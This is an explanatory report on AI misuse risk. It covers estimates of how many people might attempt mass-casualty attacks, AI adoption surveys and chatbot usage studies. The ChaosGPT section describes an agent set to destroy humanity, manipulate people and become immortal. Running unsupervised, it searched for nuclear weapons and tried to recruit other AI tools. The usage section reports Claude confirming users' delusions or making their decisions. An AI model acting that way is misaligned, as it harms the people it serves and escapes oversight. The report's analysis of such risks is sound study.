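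One attempt can also cause another. Bostrom expects mass destruction to attract more people once somebody has done it, because everyone would then know it was possible. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. He also cites studies suggesting that media reports of suicides and public shootings lead to further cases. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons. Because of imitation, the number of attempts in quiet years is a poor guide to how many would follow a widely reported attack. A failed attempt can also help prevent others if it alerts the police or leads a company to block the next one.

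### Estimates of intent

Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers. About five to eight people per 100,000 die by homicide in the United States each year, and most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. Righetti lists several reasons for this. Many terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get much more easily with a bombing or an assassination. A weapon that kills indiscriminately may also kill their own supporters. A group that needs its attacks to succeed may avoid a method that nobody has made work.

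Each reason has exceptions. Doomsday cults and followers of some extreme environmental or anti-natalist ideologies (anti-natalists believe it is wrong to bring people into existence) might want to kill as many people as possible. Somebody who acts alone has fewer allies to avoid harming. And an attacker who wants to shock may choose a method because it is new. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft in the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but they went ahead.

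Righetti estimated how many out of every million people able to create a dangerous virus would spend at least a month of a given year trying to use one as a weapon. He compared several rough guides because there are almost no direct cases to count.

| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past pursuit of unconventional weapons by people who might have chosen an epidemic | about 0.01 |
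| Publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Share with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act violently on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound |
| Forecasts by experts and skilled forecasters, for science and engineering graduates | 0.01 to 100, as an upper bound |
| Righetti's own estimate for those graduates | 0.03 |
| Righetti's own estimate for biologists with laboratory doctorates | 0.3 |
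| Righetti's own estimate for everyone else | 0.01 |

The highest and lowest guides differ by a factor of several million. Even the historical ones require much judgement. For the first row, somebody had to decide whether a person who had sought a different weapon would have chosen an epidemic if that had been possible. Righetti thought that attempts to start an epidemic were probably more than ten times rarer than attacks on presidents, but used the presidential rate because the records probably omit many cases.

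Estimates based on publicly known cases could be far too low. The public record contains about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use it. The police may not publicise a plot they have stopped, and they may never learn of a person who gives up early.

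Applied to a billion people, Righetti's rate for the general population gives ten attempts a year, whereas Bostrom's one in a million gives 1,000 willing people. The two estimates are compatible because Righetti counts people who would work for a month on one particular kind of attack, while Bostrom counts anyone who would destroy a city if it were easy. But in the arithmetic above, going from ten people to 1,000 raises the chance from 10% to near certainty.

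Surveys produce far larger numbers. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues studied a "need for chaos" among 12,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground", on a scale from one to seven. The researchers then grouped people who answered similarly. One group agreed strongly with nearly every statement, including those about enjoying destruction. It made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. Another 8% to 13% of each sample, whom the researchers called rebuilders, wanted to tear down institutions but showed little interest in destruction for its own sake.

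Three per cent of a billion users would be 30 million people, and almost none of them will ever attempt mass murder. The survey measured attitudes, and its closest question about behaviour asked people in two countries how likely they were to do things like join an illegal protest. Careless answers are another problem. In the American and British surveys, many people in a middle group, whose answers stayed near the midpoint, admitted that they tend not to take surveys seriously. If only one respondent in a hundred gave extreme answers as a joke, those respondents would outnumber a one-in-ten-million minority by 100,000 to one. Only about one in 800 surveys of this size would include a member of that minority.

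The survey is evidence that some real people wish for destruction. It also suggests that the number of potential attackers could change. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* describes the need for chaos as a mindset that arises from both personality and circumstances, particularly when people who care about status feel rejected. An estimate made in a calm decade might therefore be too low for a turbulent one.

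### Familiar weapons

Violent groups' actions are easier to observe than people's wishes. According to HSToday's *Strategic Lethality*, there were 58,898 terrorist incidents worldwide between 2018 and 2024, and attackers used firearms in 44% of them, more often than any other weapon. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, in *Rifling Through the Terrorists’ Arsenal*, point out that weapons differ in what they can do and so suit different operations. For example, someone who wants to kill a particular official has little use for a weapon that kills at random.

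Attempts to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are much rarer than terrorist incidents in general. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites a database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which groups or individuals outside governments pursued or tried to use such weapons. That is fewer than 20 a year, compared with more than 8,000 terrorist incidents a year in the other count. START, a terrorism research consortium, puts the number of actual uses by terrorists at over 200. Most caused few casualties, though a handful caused many.

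These counts support the view that few people combine intent, persistence and skill, but they are weaker evidence that few people have the intent. A group may use only guns because guns serve its purpose, because it tried something more destructive and failed, or because it never tried what looked impossible. If a more destructive weapon became easy to make, only the first kind of group would still choose guns. START warns that past trends may not be a reliable guide to the future. Twenty recorded cases a year, or one every two or three weeks, is also not a negligible number.

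Terrorist groups' preference for familiar methods can change. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) describes how armed terrorist groups in almost every modern conflict have taken up drones. Dass attributes the change partly to conditions inside the groups and partly to outside enablers. However, adopting drones is a much smaller step for an armed group than adopting a weapon that could kill millions.

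### If AI supplies the missing skill

If a lack of skill is what holds people back, a technology that teaches the skill could make the historical record much less reassuring. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in 100,000 would like to cause mass harm, one in 100 of those would persist, and one in 100 of those who persist has the skill. Among a billion people, that leaves 10,000 who are willing, 100 who persist and one who could make a serious attempt. If an AI supplies the skill, the number of serious attempts rises from one to 100, even though people are no more malicious than before. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% to about 63%.

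Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled among them might gain most from AI. On this view, people who want to kill are seldom skilled, and their lack of skill has protected everyone else.

Righetti's estimates assume nearly the opposite about who is most likely to try. He assumes that biologists with laboratory doctorates are thirty times as likely to try as the general population, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to think they could succeed. He mentions the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. If Righetti is right, the people an AI newly enables are less dangerous on average than those who already had the skill. In his model, an AI that gave another tenth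 of science and engineering graduates the laboratory skills and helped with planning would raise the number of capable people elevenfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

The two views differ over how much each new capable person adds to the risk, but both imply that the risk rises as more people gain the skill. Righetti also thinks that skill affects intent, because somebody who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than somebody who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. In his scenario with AI, he therefore doubled the rate of attempts among people without biology doctorates. A model that holds intent fixed while AI improves the odds of success would leave out these extra attempts.

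People who want to cause mass harm may lack more than skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder with some rungs missing. AI can add rungs, but the attacker still can't climb if others are absent. Advice doesn't provide money, materials or a place to work, and it doesn't stop a neighbour from calling the police. The risk might therefore barely change when an AI supplies nine of ten requirements, then rise sharply when a later one supplies the tenth.

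Trials that compare novices with and without AI can test part of this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because company tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This precaution is not evidence of how many novices want such help.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user asked an AI agent to destroy humanity. The user had made the agent, ChaosGPT, by modifying Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model write its own next instructions and work through a task in steps. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, read and save files, run code and communicate with other agents. The user told it to play a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

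According to Greek Reporter, the user gave the program five goals: to destroy humanity, take control of the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user also set it to run without stopping for approval. When the program displayed a warning and asked for confirmation, the user typed "y".

A video of about 25 minutes showed what the agent did next. Know Your Meme dates the video to 5 April and reports that the agent looked up nuclear weapons, tried and failed to recruit other AI tools, and posted tweets. Futurism noted no apparent damage to human society.

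The episode proves that someone will ask an AI to cause mass harm, so any argument that an AI is safe because nobody would do so is false. This was already true when agents were new and barely worked. But one case doesn't give a rate, because nobody counted the people who used the same program for something else. The user's intent is also unclear. They published the experiment on YouTube and Twitter, which fits entertaining an audience better than preparing a massacre, so it would be a mistake to count them among the 100 people in the arithmetic, who were assumed to be making a serious attempt.

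The episode doesn't prove that asking an AI to cause mass harm is dangerous either, because the agent had no realistic way to do serious harm, even with a goal, several tools and permission to continue without supervision. Its failure is equally poor evidence about later agents, because it reflects what a 2023 model could do.

A more capable agent could make the user's seriousness less important. ChaosGPT's user only had to write five goals and confirm them, with no need to study for years or keep working after repeated failures. ChaosGPT accepted the goals but got no further than web searches and tweets. In the invented example, 10,000 people were willing but only 100 would persist. If an agent accepted their requests and had the skill and persistence to carry them out, all 10,000 could cause mass harm, and so could anyone who typed the request as a joke or out of curiosity.

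## How fast people take up AI: diffusion theory and surveys

How fast people take up an AI affects how much harm it does, because they need time to notice and correct faults. Research on earlier technologies suggests that even very useful ones take decades to change how people work. Whether AI will be as slow is one of the main disputes about its risks.

### Farmers and factories

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the best-known scheme in this research in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He divided people into five groups by how early they adopted something new, such as a better kind of seed corn. The first 2.5% are innovators, who like risk and can absorb a failure. The next 13.5% are early adopters, whose neighbours ask them for advice. The early majority, 34%, follows once the new thing has been shown to work. The late majority, another 34%, joins because of cost or social pressure.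 Rogers called the last 16% laggards. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The percentages refer to everyone who eventually adopts, so nobody can be sure which group a technology has reached while it is still spreading.

People can also adopt a technology long before they get much out of it. The economist Paul David studied this with electric motors, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest alone, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave the machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the production line. They also had to change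 how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they learned to do only by experiment.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish invention, which produces a new method such as the large language model, from innovation, which turns the method into products. Diffusion, the adoption of those products, comes last and may require new habits, new ways of running a firm and new laws. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but it doesn't make a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner.

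Some of their evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

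Everyday use was also lighter than the headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If the same share of workers used it, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so slow diffusion gives firms and regulators time to correct mistakes. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each year and takes two years to fix. It harms about 400 people if the number of users grows steadily from one million to three million in that time, and about 10,000 if the number grows steadily to 99 million. They accept that regulators might act too late if adoption were very rapid, but in 2025 had seen no example of this in tasks with serious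 consequences.

Reluctant users might also slow the development of AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra described the argument that an agent for booking travel has to fail under real conditions to learn, and people may not want to use it while it is still failing. How much this slows development depends on how much practice a system needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, points out in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far fewer willing passengers than today's self-driving cars did.

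### No new equipment needed

A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, but most people already own the phone or computer they need to try a chatbot. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the sepsis tool a poor comparison. To adopt it, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay for the software, connect it to its systems and train its staff. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing, without involving the hospital. According to the market research firm Sensor Tower, as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users faster than any previous app.

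Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months and its next 100 million in about a year. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

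That last example also supports the other side. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the type of model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. This change didn't take decades because the developer changed a default, so users didn't have to change their habits themselves. Changing a default won't reorganize a law firm, but it can quickly change what an individual user relies on.

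The two sides also disagree about how much doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions differ, and patients are affected only when a doctor changes a treatment because of the answer, which neither figure measures.

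*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence on diffusion mixed and notes that electricity also took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. A lag in the productivity figures therefore doesn't show whether AI will transform the economy slowly or not at all. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that much more capable systems could solve the problems of their own deployment, for instance by learning on the job how a particular office works. Surveys of people using today's systems can't test this argument.

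### When a few adopters are enough

Even if most people took up AI slowly, a few fast adopters might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their newest models, and little regulation stops them from doing so immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

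Deliberate attacks need even fewer adopters. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them cheaply.

The speed of diffusion therefore matters more for some harms than for others. Wrong medical answers and leaked documents increase roughly in proportion to use, so slow uptake limits them. A harm that one person could cause becomes possible as soon as the first willing and able person gets access, which for a public chatbot could be the day of its release.

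Slow diffusion can even make such an attack more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to lie outside the model, such as email filters and checks on orders for biological materials. But companies and public bodies have to adopt stronger defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations change slowly. An attacker working alone can start using AI without an organisation's approval. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of past technologies.

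### Counting users

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and published the results in June. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 33% in the summer of 2024. But Pew changed the wording between the two surveys. In 2024, it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once and given up, and this could make the increase look smaller than it was. It also asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so it may have missed people who used one without knowing the word, which could make the increase look larger.

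Two such points say little about where the curve will end. A common formula for an S-curve is

$$\text{share of users at time } t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the share who will eventually use the technology, $r$ is the speed of growth and $t_0$ is the moment when half of those people have started. If everyone will eventually use chatbots, a curve through Pew's two figures reaches about 85% in early 2030. If 40% of adults never will, a curve through the same figures has already begun to flatten and stays just below 60%.

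Other measures of AI use give quite different results. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked how often people used AI "for personal activities", which covers more than chatbots. In its poll of 1,090 US adults on 7–9 November 2025, 21% said they used AI daily, up from 14% in April, and 38% said they never used it, down from 51%.

| What the researchers measured in the United States | Date | Result |
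|---|---|---|
| Adults who read AI summaries above search results (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | 60% |
| Adults who ever use AI for personal activities (NORC) | November 2025 | about 62% |
| Adults who ever use chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | 49% |
| Adults who use chatbots daily (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | 24% |
| Share of working hours spent using generative AI (cited by Narayanan and Kapoor) | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |

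Search summaries differ from the rest because many readers never decided to adopt anything. The search engine put an AI answer at the top of the page, and they read it. Another 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had read one.

In the largest international survey, researchers at the University of Melbourne questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 66% intentionally used AI regularly, though only 46% were willing to trust it. Regular use was more common in emerging economies (80%) than in advanced ones (58%). In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI likewise reports that ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, relative to each region's starting level. Forecasts based only on American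 surveys could therefore miss much of the growth and many of the places where new users will encounter a system's faults.

### Use that employers do not see

The same international survey asked more than 32,000 workers about AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to a public chatbot. Two thirds relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of it.

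Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, a smaller share than admitted breaking a policy. Some may have broken more general rules, such as confidentiality rules, or the two questions may have gone to different groups of employees. The percentages are also shares of people, so they don't show whether a typical worker hid using AI for one email or for a year's reports. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the survey and sells advice on trustworthy AI, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, although the university team conducted the research independently.

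Even if the true figures are much lower, they still support the AI Futures Project's claim that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. A company's slow approval process doesn't protect its data if staff are already using a chatbot on their phones. Hidden use also weakens the argument that slow diffusion leaves time to correct errors, because a manager who doesn't know that AI wrote a report can't trace the report's mistakes to AI.

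However, an employee who secretly uses a chatbot can write reports faster but can't secretly reorganise a company. The changes that David found necessary in factories required owners and workers to act openly. Hidden use may therefore spread errors and leaks well before it brings the larger economic gains. In that case, productivity statistics would be a poor guide to how much risk people were already taking.

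### Worry and restraint

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was too quick (76% versus 54%). In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. A YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June found that majorities in every party and age group thought the same.

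Yet the share of US adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the question's wording again changed. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that people in 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT, had become less trusting and more worried as adoption increased.

These totals don't show that worried individuals use AI as much as everyone else, because worry could be concentrated among people who avoid it. But since 49% of adults in Pew's survey used chatbots and 63% thought AI was moving too fast, at least 12% must be in both groups. That is about a quarter of chatbot users, and the true share could be much higher. Age differences suggest a large overlap. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, and those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of people aged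 50 or over).

Comparisons between countries seem to show the opposite. In emerging economies, where more people use AI, 57% trust it, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Trust may encourage use, but good experiences with AI may also create trust, and people with fewer alternatives may gain more from using AI. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society.

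A person with both beliefs has little reason to stop using AI. Cancelling one account wouldn't slow the industry, and it might put the person at a disadvantage. Half the employees in the international survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. General worry about the pace of AI therefore poorly predicts whether people will limit their own use. It may better predict which rules they will accept for everyone. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and rules for that purpose could slow diffusion even if few people limited their own use.

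People do seem to be selective about which tasks they use AI for. In the same poll, shortly before the midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. The lower figure may reflect restraint, although many people choose a party without consulting anything.

### Intensity, honesty and imagined choices

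Surveys of whether people have ever used AI can miss growth in use among existing users. OpenAI analysed a sample of ChatGPT accounts opened from October 2025 onwards. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task figure is weaker evidence of growth because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can never fall. The increase in messages matters for risk. If the number of users and the number of messages each one sends both rise by 50%, total use more than doubles, but a survey of ever-use would show only the increase in users.

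Respondents also misreport what they do. Some fail to recognise AI inside another product. Workers who hide their chatbot use from their employer may also hide it from a researcher, while others may exaggerate their use to seem up to date. Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice, compared with 32% in the KFF poll, which asked about health information.

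Questions about imagined choices are even less reliable. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and stopped at 251 hotels and restaurants. Only one turned them away. When he later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Part of the difficulty is that a written question leaves out most of the situation in which people will decide, including who will decide, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk.

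Asking people whether they would let an AI manage their money has the same weakness. The question leaves out the price, the time saved, what colleagues are doing and whether the feature is already switched on. It also treats handing over control as a single decision, though people may do it in small steps.

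## What records of chatbot conversations show

A company that runs a chatbot can learn what people use it for from records of their conversations, without having to ask them. Those records can show how often people put a system to each use, which is a number needed in the formula for expected harm. But they show much less about what happened after a conversation ended, and the published samples leave out many of the people who matter most for risk.

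### How a usage study works

The standard example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard. The researchers randomly selected about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. After a program removed names and other identifying details, a language model sorted the messages into categories by following written instructions, so no researcher read the messages. One instruction was to judge whether a message was probably part of somebody's job, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message unrelated to work.

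Many messages are unclear on their own. For example, "10 more" makes sense only alongside the user's previous request for things to do with teenagers. The researchers therefore gave the model up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation.

To check the model's sorting, the researchers compared its labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. This let people read the conversations without invading anyone's privacy. The model's labels correlated highly with the human ones. However, people who have agreed to publish their chats may write differently from people confiding in private, so the model could be less accurate on private messages. The human labels are also guesses, since nobody asked the users what they had wanted.

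With a sample this large, chance alone shifts a share of 50% by only about 0.1 percentage points in either direction. Larger errors can come from the choice of categories, how conversations were sorted into them, and conversations missing from the sample.

### From work to everyday advice

The share of ChatGPT messages that had nothing to do with work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled in that time, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. New users were not the main cause of the shift, because people who had joined earlier changed their habits in much the same way.

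By mid-2025, more than three quarters of conversations fell into three categories. Practical guidance, at about 29%, covers advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan for a particular runner. Seeking information, at 24%, covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Writing made up another 24%, and two thirds of it was changing text the user had supplied. The difference between guidance and information matters for overreliance because a user can check a qualifying time against another source, but can't find the same training plan elsewhere to compare.

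OpenAI has since published a longer series, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), covering one million messages a month up to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files in the series. Work made up 32.2% of messages in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024. Practical guidance had been the largest category every month since March 2025.

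| Share of ChatGPT messages | 2025 study, mid-2024 | 2025 study, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

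Joining the two series would be a mistake, because personal use would appear to fall from 73% to 67.8% after mid-2025, although it rose by 19 points over the whole of Signals. The series also differ at the start. The 2025 study found that 53% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024, but the share in Signals was 48.4% one month later, even though personal use was growing at the time.

Both projects used the same instructions to sort messages, but they sorted different messages. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the latest version of Signals increased the monthly sample from 300,000 to one million and restated the figures for earlier months. Signals also includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, while the 2025 study excluded users who said they were younger, which would have kept people who gave no age.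 It isn't clear how much each change contributed to the gap of nearly five points, but the larger sample alone can't explain it, because random error was already small.

The same problem affects other categories. In the 2025 study, seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of messages in a year. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes a smaller rise in Signals, to about 20%. The direction of these changes is therefore more reliable than their size.

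Use of AI for technical help may be growing elsewhere even as it falls in chat records. Signals leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to such tools.

The people sending the messages have changed too. Adults under 25 sent 39.3% of them in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. At work, many users want help with more than editing text. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions accounted for 21.6% of work requests in the United States, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% within a year. A colleague will often read a report before it goes out, but there may be no one to check a decision about a customer or the user's own health.

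### An independent panel and a rival chatbot

Researchers can also collect conversations from users instead of the company. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of people in the United States volunteered a year of their ChatGPT conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026. The results cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images.

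The Rutgers result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that practical guidance is the largest category, because OpenAI sorts messages by the kind of help a person wants and Rutgers sorts conversations by subject. A request for a letter disputing a hospital bill would probably count as writing in OpenAI's system and might count as health in the Rutgers system. The share also depends on how health is defined. Within the panel, it rose from 10.2% to 22% when a classifier looked for health in every conversation and counted emotional support.

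Programming and work are more common uses of Claude than of ChatGPT. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that about 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Earlier reports in the series used seven-day samples, which can miss seasonal swings. For example, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

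Personal use also seems to have grown on Claude. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's March report, says it rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% and work stayed almost level. Anthropic then changed its sampling for June, so the June figures can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

Users of both companies' chatbots seek health advice at similar hours. Requests to Claude for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m., and in the Rutgers panel the share of conversations about health is highest at 5 and 6 a.m., at about one in eight. Most clinics are closed then, so a chatbot may be the only source of advice a person can reach. This makes a good answer more valuable and a bad one more dangerous.

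### Companionship and emotional support

Chatterji and colleagues found that people rarely used ChatGPT for companionship. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders had put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but it drew on posts and articles collected by hand from sites such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to write a post about confiding in a chatbot than about using one to shorten an email, so this method probably exaggerated how common therapy and companionship were.

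At the volume of June 2025, even 1.9% of messages is about 50 million a day.

The true share may also be higher than 1.9%. OpenAI's classifier gives each message only one label, so a request for help wording a message to an estranged sister could count as writing. In the Rutgers panel, 22% of conversations concerned health, and 20% of those involved emotional support, or about 4.4% of all conversations. The two figures are based on different people and different measures, but together they suggest that emotional support makes up less than 10% of use. On Claude, its share of conversations is higher at weekends.

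How much people use a chatbot may be a poor guide to whether it does them good. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. For example, wellbeing was associated with how intentional their use was. This association can't show which came first, since people who are already doing well may find it easier to use anything deliberately. Experiments that randomly assign people to use a chatbot are better suited to that question.

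### Users who hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed search for users giving up their own judgement. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers did most of the work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

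A transcript seldom shows a person's deepest values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, or a user let Claude make moral judgements or decisions across many parts of life. A conversation with this potential isn't necessarily harmful, since a patient who relies on a doctor is in a similar position and usually benefits.

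A small model first removed conversations to which the question was barely relevant, such as routine programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and also rated circumstances that might make a user easier to influence. The table combines rates from Anthropic's summary with the study's figures for conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs or acted against their values.

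| What the model looked for | Rate per conversation | Approximate number in the sample | Approximate number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 | 76,000 |
| Severe potential for value judgements that are not the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | 700 | 48,000 |
| Severe potential for actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 17,000 |
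| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 1 in 2,100 | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 1 in 5,600 | 270 | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 330 | 4,500 | 300,000 |
| Severe attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 1,250 | 83,000 |
| Severe dependence on the AI | 1 in 2,500 | 600 | 40,000 |

Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. Actual use may be far higher. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, or about 2.5 billion a day. If each session contained one conversation and Claude's rate applied to all six chatbots, about 1.9 million conversations a day would have severe potential for false beliefs. Both assumptions are doubtful, because people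 can open an app without starting a conversation, and other chatbots attract different users and respond differently.

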